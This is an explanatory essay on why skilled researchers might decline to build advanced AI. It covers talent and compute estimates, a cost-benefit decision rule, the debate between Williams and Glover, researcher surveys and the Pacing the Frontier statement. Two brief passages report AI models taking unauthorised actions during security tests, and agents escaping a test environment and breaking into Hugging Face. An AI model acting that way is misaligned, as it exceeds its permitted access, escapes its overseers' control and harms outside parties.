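# Why researchers capable of building advanced AI might decline to build it: incentives, alternatives and the Soviet nuclear scientist precedent

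## Who could build advanced AI, and what counts as declining?

Advanced AI means AI systems at least as capable as the best that exist today, including future systems that would outperform people at most intellectual work. A few companies and institutes build such systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West and DeepSeek in China. They depend on a fairly small group of specialists, some of whom think the work could end in catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The greatest worry is superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all intellectual tasks.

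People who hold such views could decline to do capability research, which aims to make AI systems more capable rather than safer or better understood. The effect of their declining would depend on how many of them there are and what else the research requires.

### Chips, money and people

Training an AI model means adjusting the numbers inside it until its output improves. The largest models have hundreds of billions of these numbers or more. The arithmetic is simple, but there is an enormous amount of it, and it runs on specialised chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) says that training at the leading edge requires many thousands of advanced chips. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). At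 that price, ten thousand would cost over $300 million.

Developers now commit far larger sums. Anthropic told the US securities regulator in November 2026 that it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that this spending is spread over the next two decades and that the company's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion. The commitments therefore equal about thirteen years of sales at that rate. Even a highly skilled researcher can't build at this scale alone, and one who leaves an AI developer loses access to its chips.

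The researchers contribute better methods. Scher and colleagues treat improved algorithms as the second driver of AI progress, alongside chips, because a better method can produce a more capable model with the same computation, or an equally capable one with less. The improvements can come in pretraining, where a model learns from a vast body of text, mostly by predicting it; in post-training, which shapes the result into a useful assistant or agent; or in how the finished model is run.

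Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI, according to the resignation post that Revkin reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026). At first the job felt to Coxon much like any other mathematical research, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on a New York Magazine feature about people who left AI developers. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, "used to wish it was easier to find big training wins" but by July 2026 half wished it were harder.

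### How many people

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a legally enforced halt to the development of more capable AI. Their paper includes a draft treaty, and the notes to Article IX estimate how many people such a halt would concern. They put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, and say that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is commonly thought critical. About 70,000 people, by their estimate, attend the top AI conferences.

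The 5,000 starts from the names that six developers published alongside a model.

| Model | Developer | People listed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Google | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 559 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 199 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 168 |
| Total | | 2,708 |

Anthropic and xAI publish too little for their researchers to be counted, and other companies may also have capable teams, so the paper raises its estimate from 2,708 to 5,000. Almost half of the final figure is an allowance for people nobody has listed. This allowance works against the paper's argument that governments could keep track of top researchers, because a smaller group would be easier to track.

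The lists also measure different things. Google credits nearly six times as many people as DeepSeek, which could reflect a larger team or more generous crediting. A researcher who changed employer may appear twice, and one who worked on some other model may not appear at all. The companies have also kept hiring. Mowshowitz reproduces headcounts that Andrew Trask took from LinkedIn in July 2026: 5,567 people at Anthropic, 10,473 at OpenAI and 10,219 at Google DeepMind, or 26,259 in all. Those totals include non-technical staff such as lawyers and salespeople, so they don't replace the 5,000, but three companies of that size could easily employ more than 5,000 technical people between them. The 5,000 is best read as an order of magnitude, since the true number could plausibly be 15,000 but is unlikely to be as low as 500.

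The figure of "hundreds" has weaker support. Scher and colleagues base it on a 2025 interview in which David Luan, head of an Amazon research lab, put the number of people he would trust to develop a leading model with a huge computing budget at "sub-150". This is one manager's judgement, and another might trust more people. The group is still plausibly small, because much of the skill is probably tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and by working in a team rather than from documents. Few people have had the chance to learn it on the largest training runs, since few organisations can pay for one.

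Some capable people work outside the AI developers. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 1,100 of the roughly 3.27 million employees at 403 consulting firms had serious machine-learning research skills, with an 80 percent interval from 252 to 3,165. The researchers scored LinkedIn résumés with keyword filters and language models. They also gave eight firms a three-day research task, and five did well enough to earn at least a conditional recommendation for technical safety work. The count is shaky, however, because in validation tests the method wrongly flagged about 7 percent of unqualified people, which would produce over 200,000 false positives among 3.27 million. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the researchers' prior assumption about how rare such people are. When they ran the same procedure on Anthropic, it found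 9 researchers among 2,000 staff, a result they call implausible.

These counts include only human researchers, but AI systems are taking over part of the research. Rijo reports that Anthropic warned investors in its amended filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. Such a developer might need fewer people, or might depend even more on the few who direct the AI systems.

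### Ways of declining

Declining, in the broad sense, means not doing capability research that one could do. It includes never entering the field, refusing a single project, switching to safety work, resigning, and stopping for a time. These choices vary greatly in what the person gives up and in their effect on AI development.

People who decline by never entering the field leave almost no record of it. A machine-learning engineer at a consulting firm who has the skills to join an AI developer may be giving up a lot of money, or may never have had an offer. Schons and colleagues did not ask the thousand or so people they counted why they worked where they did, so some of them may have declined in this way, but the count is not evidence that any did. Never entering also usually has little effect on a developer, because it hires the next applicant. The size of the effect depends on replaceability,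 the degree to which someone else would do the same work if one person refused.

A person can also refuse a particular piece of work and keep the job. Biologists did something like this in 1975 at the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Scher and colleagues recount that the conference led to voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The scientists gave up those experiments and continued the rest of their research. Each person gives up little by refusing in this way, and if everyone in the field complies, it can stop the specific work completely while leaving the rest of the field free to advance.

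When researchers move to safety work, capability research loses their labour. 不懂经 mentions former employees of AI developers who founded independent auditing organisations such as AVERI, so that the companies would no longer assess themselves. Founders of a new organisation probably give up a lot of money. A researcher who transfers to a safety team in the same company may give up very little, and the company keeps a skilled employee.

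Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows how much of a departure's effect can come from publicity. Losing one pretraining researcher is unlikely to have slowed the company much. But his post had over 115 million views within days, and two senior colleagues, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed parts of it while remaining at Anthropic, according to Nolan. Coxon left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, and so lost them, as Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026). He kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Mills notes that other researchers who quit over safety had worked for years first and had presumably collected their shares, so leaving cost them less.

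A much larger group would stop, or at least slow down, only if others did too. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and by September more than 1,300 had signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, explained that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both stopped.

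Signing the statement carried little risk, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. By Trask's count, about 4 percent of employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed by the evening of July 28, with the highest share, 9.8 percent, at Anthropic. No developer stops until the others agree, but an agreement that held would apply to all of them at once, which no resignation can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds the same condition in Anthropic's October filing, in which the company says it would accept embedded evaluators on its own but wants the rest of any pacing to apply across the industry.

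Companies sometimes pause training unilaterally, for a limited time and a narrow purpose. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models took unauthorised actions during security tests. Over the same period, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

### Three reasons to hold back

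A person may hold back for three reasons. The first is conscience, if they believe the work is wrong or too dangerous. The second is a good outside option, meaning the best job or life they could have instead. The third is deterrence, if the prospect of punishment or other harm discourages them.

An observer often can't tell which of these motives led a researcher to decline. If governments enact a halt and a pretraining researcher takes a job in drug discovery, she may think the halt is right, she may be drawn by good pay, or she may be afraid of prison. A researcher can also have several motives at once. Scher and colleagues write, "Most researchers want to be law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens," a description that combines respect for the law (or fear of it) with the need for a decent job.

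Giving up money is some evidence of a researcher's motives. Coxon left just before a payout, when he had a financial reason to stay, so conscience is the most likely explanation. His OpenAI shares presumably made it easier to act on. People who left after their shares vested may have been just as sincere, but their timing is weaker evidence of it. Deterrence explains hardly any of the restraint among AI researchers so far, because capability research is legal.

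A researcher's reason for declining matters once circumstances change. Someone who declines because they have a comfortable job elsewhere may reconsider if that job disappears or a rival offers more. Someone who declines out of conscience might still refuse after losing a salary, but conscience varies from person to person and won't stop a colleague who sees no danger. Threats work only on people the authorities can find and punish.

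People turn to the Soviet weapons scientists in large part because one of these explanations suddenly stopped applying to them, which helps separate it from the others. After 1991 thousands of weapons experts lost their pay at about the same time. Western governments feared a weapons brain drain, the movement of these experts or their knowledge to states or groups seeking weapons. Yet few are known to have sold what they knew. This is not a clean test, partly because foreign governments introduced redirection programmes, which pay weapons experts to do civilian work. The best known, the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), began funding projects in 1994. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their own proposal because a halt would leave AI researchers in a similar position, with rare skills, no legal way to use them in their old jobs, and possibly someone abroad willing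 to pay for them.

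## Would someone who saw the danger refuse to build it?

Conscience might look like the most dependable of these motives. Building advanced AI takes unusual ability, and perhaps anyone with that ability would also see the danger and refuse to build it. If so, nobody would need to enforce anything, because anyone still willing to build the technology would lack the ability.

This argument has two premises, that skill brings insight into the danger and that this insight leads to refusal. Few people seem to have defended both outright. A similar intuition about machines rather than their makers appears in *The genie knows but doesn't care*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. It holds that an AI "smart enough to be dangerous" should also be smart enough to make itself safe. A commenter objected that humans are smart enough to be dangerous, yet often fail to make themselves safe even when they try.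 In other early forum debates, some people expected the reverse of the argument, that anyone with the talent and drive to build such a system would have no patience for theorising about its safety.

### Skill without insight

An engineer can build something without being able to predict its behaviour, and modern AI is an extreme case because training a model doesn't require a theory of what it will do in new situations. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), guessed that the fastest route to human-level AI was a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower algorithms. He contrasted this with autopilot software, where engineers choose an architecture that gives them guarantees about behaviour. Researchers who are good at the fast route may therefore lack the skills to build AI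 safely.

High intelligence doesn't guarantee good judgement either. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) remarks in *The Singularity* that intelligence may correlate closely with the capacity to calculate and less closely with the capacity for wisdom, depending on how one measures it.

Experts who have studied the warnings still disagree about them. Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build general-purpose AI, had at least skimmed everything on the subject by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known author of such warnings. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he reports finding no clear logical argument that an advanced AI without a provably safe design would probably end in disaster. By contrast, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's models, says in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that many of the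 reassuring arguments are only the intuitions of people who feel certain. Whichever of them is right, many highly skilled people are badly wrong about the danger, so skill alone can't be enough to recognize it.

It is more plausible that skill only makes researchers more likely to see the danger. That would be less comforting than it sounds, because if those who see it refuse to build advanced AI, companies will recruit from those who don't, and the people doing the work will be less worried than the field as a whole.

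### Insight without refusal

Yudkowsky's own history is evidence against the other premise, that someone who saw the danger would refuse to build it. Before becoming a leading opponent of building superintelligence, he set out to build it. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls that by 2001 he had noticed the problem of making it friendly to humans, and still did not say "Stop". Stopping would have lowered his status, but mostly he flinched from no longer being able to say that he was ready to start coding. Above all, he had not realised "on a gut level" that nature was allowed to kill him. This is one person's memory of his own motives, but it believably explains how someone can recognise a danger and carry on.

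Evan Hubinger sees a high risk of extinction but still works at Anthropic, where he works on safety. For people who hold such views, staying may be reasonable by their own standards, depending on what they value and how much difference they think they make. It doesn't necessarily mean they are confused or weak-willed.

### A decision rule

Suppose a researcher is choosing between a job in capability research and her outside option, and can put a rough money value on everything she cares about. Five quantities matter:

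- *w* is the value to her of the building job, including pay, status and interest.
- *v* is the value of her outside option.
- *m* is the moral cost to her of taking part, whatever effect she has.
- *d* is the rise in the chance of catastrophe that her taking part would cause.
- *L* is the value she puts on avoiding the catastrophe.

Taking the job is worth *w* − *m* − *dL* to her, and declining is worth *v*. She therefore declines if

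*v* + *m* + *dL* > *w*.

Suppose the building job is worth $1 million more to a researcher than her alternative, she feels no moral discomfort about taking it, and she values avoiding catastrophe at $1 trillion. She breaks even when *d*, the amount her work would raise the risk of catastrophe, equals $1 million divided by $1 trillion, or one in a million. If *d* is higher than that, she declines.

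As *d* shrinks, the catastrophe has less effect on her decision. At zero it has none, however terrible it would be, and she would decline only if the moral cost were above $1 million. If she thinks that taking part would *lower* the risk, *d* is negative and the term *dL* becomes a reason to accept.

| Change in risk if she takes part (*d*) | Value of that change (*dL*) | She declines if her moral cost (*m*) is above |
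|---|---|---|
| +1 in 100,000 | $10 million | she declines even at zero |
| +1 in 1 million | $1 million | zero |
| +1 in 10 million | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| 0 | 0 | $1 million |
| −1 in 1 million | −$1 million | $2 million |
| −1 in 100,000 | −$10 million | $11 million |

Setting *L* at a trillion dollars values each of the world's 8 billion people at only about $125. Someone who valued every life at $1 million would break even at about one chance in 8 billion. But a researcher who cared only about her own life, and valued it at $10 million, would break even at one chance in ten. No single resignation is likely to cut the risk that much, so self-interest alone would move only researchers who expect many colleagues to stop with them. This limits the argument, made by some people who want AI companies to shut down, that even a selfish employee should stop because extinction would kill the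 employee too.

A crude estimate of *d* for a typical researcher comes from splitting an assumed 10 percent risk evenly among the roughly 5,000 technical staff of the top AI companies, which gives each a share of 20 in a million. At *L* = $1 trillion, that share is worth $20 million, easily enough to justify declining. But if a replacement would do 95 percent of what she would have done, her refusal removes only a twentieth of her share, so *d* falls to one in a million and she is back at break-even. The even split is unrealistic, since chips and money matter too and some researchers matter far more than others, but the example shows how much her decision can depend on how replaceable she is.

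### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic example of a replaceable scientist in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a book he and J. J. C. Smart wrote from opposing sides. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for people's happiness.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and the strain his wife's job puts on the family is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George tells him he opposes such weapons. The chemist replies that refusing won't make the laboratory go away, and that the post would go to a rival likely to push the research along "with greater zeal". He wants George to take the post partly because this rival alarms him.

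Everything in the decision rule except *m* favours taking the job. The job is worth far more to George than unemployment, and *d* is negative because he would advance the weapons less than his rival would. Williams thinks a utilitarian must say that George should obviously accept, and he thinks this answer is wrong.

Williams objects to what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they knowingly fail to prevent as for what they do. On that view, the rival's enthusiasm for weapons determines what George ought to do. Williams holds that each person is specially responsible for his own acts, which should follow from the commitments he takes most seriously. For Williams, it is an attack on George's integrity to demand that he set his commitments aside whenever other people's plans change which choice would have the best outcome.

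This is why integrity affects *m* and replaceability affects *d*. The rival changes what will happen to the weapons programme if George refuses, which changes *d*, but *m* stays the same because George's own work in the laboratory would be the same with or without a rival. So an AI researcher whom the company could quickly replace may still have sufficient reason to decline.

Williams would probably have objected to including *m* in the formula. If George feels distress at the thought of weapons research, the distress expresses his belief that the work is wrong. He doesn't regard it as an unpleasant experience to set against his salary. Once he treats it as a mere feeling, Williams says, it has little weight, and a strict utilitarian should perhaps give it none. Some people, then, don't trade *m* against pay, and the rule describes them only in the sense that no offer is high enough.

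Jonathan Glover, a philosopher more sympathetic to judging acts by their consequences, took up the same excuse in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). Glover points out that it would also justify working as a hired killer or running a gas chamber, since someone else can always be found to do the job. Yet the excuse is hard to refute by looking at consequences. Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help, because a full description of the act has to include the equally qualified person waiting to take the job. Glover accepts that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, according to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes.

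Glover doubts that many acts are like that. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can look for more useful research, while the other applicants may not have been choosing jobs for their usefulness. A refusal on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against such work without seeming hypocritical. Someone who accepts the job and secretly works as slowly as possible has to deceive people constantly, and Glover thinks this habit is hard to confine to one part of life. Influence can also build on itself, in what he calls a spiral, when the number of people who act in some way affects whether others join them. Glover writes that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

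Effects like these could make *d* positive even if the employer fills the vacancy at once, but they are easy to exaggerate. Glover concedes that they may not be enough for an obscure scientist with a large family and poor prospects, a description that nearly fits George. Williams complains that utilitarians often believe in quite implausible remote effects because those effects lead to the respectable answer. But an AI researcher may have more influence than George, as the huge audience for Jacob Coxon's resignation post suggests.

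Glover also has a good argument against rounding a small *d* down to zero. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals a different villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for even an imperceptible fraction of it. He treats elections differently, because a vote that doesn't change the winner has no direct effect on the result.

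AI seems to have features of both cases. The pace of capability research is a matter of degree, like the missing beans, while extinction either happens or doesn't. But nobody knows how much progress would be too much, or how much time safety researchers need. Even a small contribution to progress therefore matters, because it has a small chance of being the one that crosses the threshold.

The excuse that someone else would do the work is probably weakest for the most skilled people. If only a few hundred researchers can direct the largest training runs, a company can't easily find another, and hiring one from a competitor leaves that competitor short. An ordinary engineer whom many qualified applicants could replace can much more plausibly say that her refusal would change little. But a company that can replace one person may not be able to replace a thousand.

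### Clean hands

Someone who refuses even though *d* is zero or negative can be accused of protecting his own virtue at other people's expense. Glover makes this accusation against what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover illustrates it with the story of the onion from *The Brothers Karamazov*. A wicked old woman is being pulled out of a burning lake by an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold too, she kicks them away because it is her onion, and it breaks.

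Glover also says that people can overrule a moral feeling without losing their integrity. Someone may feel revulsion at animal experiments, think about what medicine gains from them and decide that the first reaction was excessive. He adds that we should judge people separately from their acts. A man who cannot bring himself to do something terrible may have an admirable character and still make the wrong decision.

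Williams replied in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*. He agrees that moral self-indulgence exists but says it depends on a person's motive. A man who acts out of love for Isolde has a different motive from one who acts out of concern for his image of himself as a great Tristan. Similarly, George is self-indulgent if he refuses because he cares about being the kind of person who refuses, but not if he refuses because he opposes these weapons. Williams adds that great personal sacrifice may count against the charge, which gives some defence to a researcher who leaves a fortune behind.

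I think of the two, Williams has the better account of why people refuse, and Glover the better test of whether refusing helps.

### "Better us than someone less careful"

Williams did not think integrity settles every case. In his other example, a traveller named Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one himself. Williams suspects the utilitarian is right that Jim should do it, but denies that this is obvious. Even a defender of integrity, then, may have to accept taking part in something terrible when it would clearly prevent something much worse.

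Some AI developers describe their own position in similar terms. Anthropic presents its work as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the front than to leave that place to others. In the decision rule, this amounts to claiming that *d* is negative. That is a stronger claim than replaceability, which only brings *d* close to zero. If it is true, a researcher's worry about the danger gives her a reason to join.

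Jim, however, knows exactly what will happen if he refuses. Williams discusses only such "reliable" choices, where it is certain beyond reasonable doubt that refusing leads to the worse outcome, and he accepts that a more horrible act needs a more probable benefit to justify it. No AI developer can be nearly as sure that its participation lowers the risk.

George's case doesn't fit well either. The laboratory has one vacancy, so by taking it he keeps the zealous rival out. A careful company that enters the AI race usually doesn't displace its rivals, and may make them hurry. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent if the careful company builds superintelligence first and 10 percent if anyone else does. If the company has a one in four chance of being first, its caution lowers the overall risk by half a percentage point. But if the added competition makes everyone rush and raises the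 risk by one point, the company has increased the risk on balance. These numbers are invented, but the sign of *d* depends on the real ones, which nobody has measured.

George would also help by working slowly, whereas a careful AI company has to stay near the front for its argument to work. Its employees therefore have to do good capability research, and secretly working slowly would undermine the plan.

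Some critics doubt that careful developers have any real advantage. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* argues that people can't hope to understand or control a system much smarter than they are. Any safeguards would be "only probabilistic, not airtight", and the system would find the gaps. If that is right, building superintelligence before a reckless rival does no good, since everyone dies either way. That standard is too strict, because a safeguard that halved the risk would be well worth having. But the smaller the advantage of careful developers, the less extra competition it takes to cancel it.

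The argument also depends on a less careful rival really being about to build the technology. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once he believed that Germany was not building a bomb. Every AI company, however, can point to another company as the rival, and each one's progress gives the rest a reason to continue.

The best case for a careful developer is probably that, even if it doesn't win, it can study the most capable models for dangerous behaviour, show that precautions are affordable and tell governments what is coming. Those are good reasons for a worried person to do safety research at such a company. They support joining its capability research only if the company would fall too far behind to do these things without that research, and if that person's work affects whether it keeps up.

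### Benefits and curiosity

A researcher might accept that her work adds to the risk and still think it worth doing. In a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes, Chalmers lists "a cure for all known diseases, an end to poverty" and extraordinary scientific advances among the possible benefits of an explosive growth in machine intelligence, and an end to the human race among the dangers. One can include the benefits in the rule by subtracting from its left side the amount by which her taking part raises their chance, multiplied by the value she puts on them.

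Replaceability also reduces the benefits a researcher can credit to her own work. If someone else would do the work anyway, they would bring most of the benefits as well as most of the harm. She can't fairly use her replaceability to disclaim responsibility for the danger and then take full credit for the cures.

Caution also seems likely to delay the benefits rather than destroy them, while extinction is irreversible. That is a strong reply, but people who are dying now of diseases that advanced AI might cure would not live to benefit from a delayed cure. A researcher with a sick child may weigh a ten-year delay very differently from a colleague whose family is healthy. Two people with the same estimate of *d* could reasonably disagree about how much risk to take for an earlier cure, because the answer depends partly on their values.

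Scientific curiosity affects *w*, because an absorbing problem makes the building job more attractive. Some scientists also believe that their job is to discover things and that others decide how to use them, which brings *m* close to zero. This division of labour is hard to defend for someone who expects the finished system itself to be dangerous. In *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research*, Schummer (2018) in effect rejects it for poison gas, concluding that the research itself is wrong both because of its consequences and because it violates moral duty.

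Curiosity is still a motive, and telling people that a question is dangerous may do little to make it less interesting. But curiosity also raises *v* if the outside option is interesting enough. Other mathematics might satisfy someone like Coxon, who first enjoyed pretraining as a kind of mathematics.

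## Do AI researchers who fear the technology stop building it?

Most AI researchers who fear the technology appear to keep building it. In surveys, many take the risk of extinction seriously, and more than a thousand employees of AI developers have asked the US government to help prepare for a possible slowdown. Only a handful have publicly resigned over the danger. Most of them worked on safety or governance, so capability research lost little when they left.

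### What researchers believe

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a project that asks people who publish at the main machine-learning conferences what they expect from AI. In 2022, 738 researchers replied, about 17 percent of those invited. The median respondent saw a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" (quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, 2024). Nolan reports that researchers also typically answered 5 percent when asked about AI advances causing extinction or something similarly severe, but 10 percent when asked about losing control of AI as the cause.

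Those last two answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be likelier than all the ways combined. If a change of wording can double the typical answer, a researcher who says "5 percent" may mean little more than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

AI Impacts ran a larger survey in 2023. It invited about 20,000 researchers, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and 2,778 took part. One question asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of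 AI* (2024) reports that, across four versions of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more.

People who worry about extinction may be more willing to fill in a survey about it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in the 2023 AI Impacts survey and declined to answer because he thought many of them assumed the outlook of people who expect doom. Self-selection was extreme at a Harvard event on the subject, where the audience's median estimate was about 50 percent before anyone had spoken. The AI Impacts sample is surely far less skewed. Even if everyone who ignored the 2023 invitation saw no danger, roughly a thousand respondents still put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more.

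RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a newer survey that used an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3 percent of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk, though a larger group mentioned controlling or aligning future AI. Far more people worried about how others would use AI once it left the laboratory. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, since someone can see a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry most about misuse. But people are less likely to give up a career over a danger that isn't their main worry.

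Researchers' calm about AI risk may come partly from unfamiliarity with the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety.

Fear seems to be greater inside at least some AI developers. Jacob Coxon wrote in a resignation post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express more fear in private. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to oversee AI systems, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". These are impressions from two worried people at a company with a reputation for caution, and Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed the stakes. But in 2023 the chief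 executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Anthropic's, signed a one-sentence statement, reported by Time, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Anthropic's staff seem to be more worried about AI than other researchers are, perhaps because a company that promises to be careful attracts people who think care is needed. If worried people generally refused to build AI, we would expect the staff of AI developers to be less worried than other researchers.

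Researchers who estimate the probability of catastrophe may also be less convinced of the danger than their numbers suggest. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that a 10 percent "p(doom)", slang for that probability, can be shorthand inside an AI company for enormous uncertainty. Almost nobody would board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing, but a researcher who uses the figure to express uncertainty may not feel the urge to stop building AI.

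### What they say they would do

Surveys about military work come closer to measuring what researchers would refuse to do. In a 2021 paper, Baobao Zhang and colleagues reported that the machine-learning researchers they surveyed overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Respondents opposed other military work less strongly, especially logistics. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, asked AI professionals in US industry about Pentagon-funded projects, and more felt positive or neutral about such work than negative.

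Many researchers, then, object to particular uses of their skills but would accept related ones. A researcher can refuse to write targeting software and continue their career relatively easily. The uses of advanced AI can't be separated as cleanly, because the same training run may make a model better at both planning cyberattacks and finding drugs. Refusing in a questionnaire also has no consequences, so these answers probably overstate how many people would refuse a real assignment from their manager.

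### Pacing the Frontier

The nearest thing to a collective declaration about advanced AI is *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement by employees of AI developers. The companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and the signatories warn that AI capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They argue that society may need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They say the tools for slowing everyone together don't yet exist, and they want the US government to help develop them.

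The statement sets no date or threshold for a slowdown. It doesn't commit its signatories to stop, refuse or resign, or even to stop if enough others do.

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A copy of the signatory list made that day has 1,134 entries. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day later, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives 1,324 for August 2. Press reports in September still said "more than 1,300", so most signatories seem to have signed within a week.

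The first day's list includes 533 people at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The chief executive of Inherent, a smaller AI company, also signed. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, had signed by August. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios.

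Some signatories worked outside safety research. At least six OpenAI employees gave job titles in pretraining, which is capability research, and two people at Anthropic described themselves as recruiters. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names. Some may just have wanted to avoid attention, but others perhaps feared trouble at work even for signing such a mild request.

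People signed with different aims. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, opposed stopping and wanted only to be ready for a change of pace. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause". A signature is therefore poor evidence that someone would stop work, even if everyone else stopped.

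Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the text understates the danger. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2 to 20 percent chance of collapsing or a 90 percent chance, he argued, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz replied that the vagueness was deliberate and that a blunter statement would have had fewer signatures. Both points seem right, but the vague wording also makes it hard to know how much the signatories agree on.

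Companies can also endorse a slowdown without acting on it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, responded to the autumn's warnings by noting that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. On September 6 Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". Nine days earlier, OpenAI had begun training its most powerful model yet. This doesn't contradict Pachocki's statement, since he gave no date for "much longer", and he did favour both voluntary steps and binding rules to slow the industry. But his case shows how someone can believe that the work must slow down soon and still take part in the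 next round of it.

### The people who left

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's models, left Google in 2023 at 75, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. His departure at that age is weak evidence of what a mid-career researcher would do.

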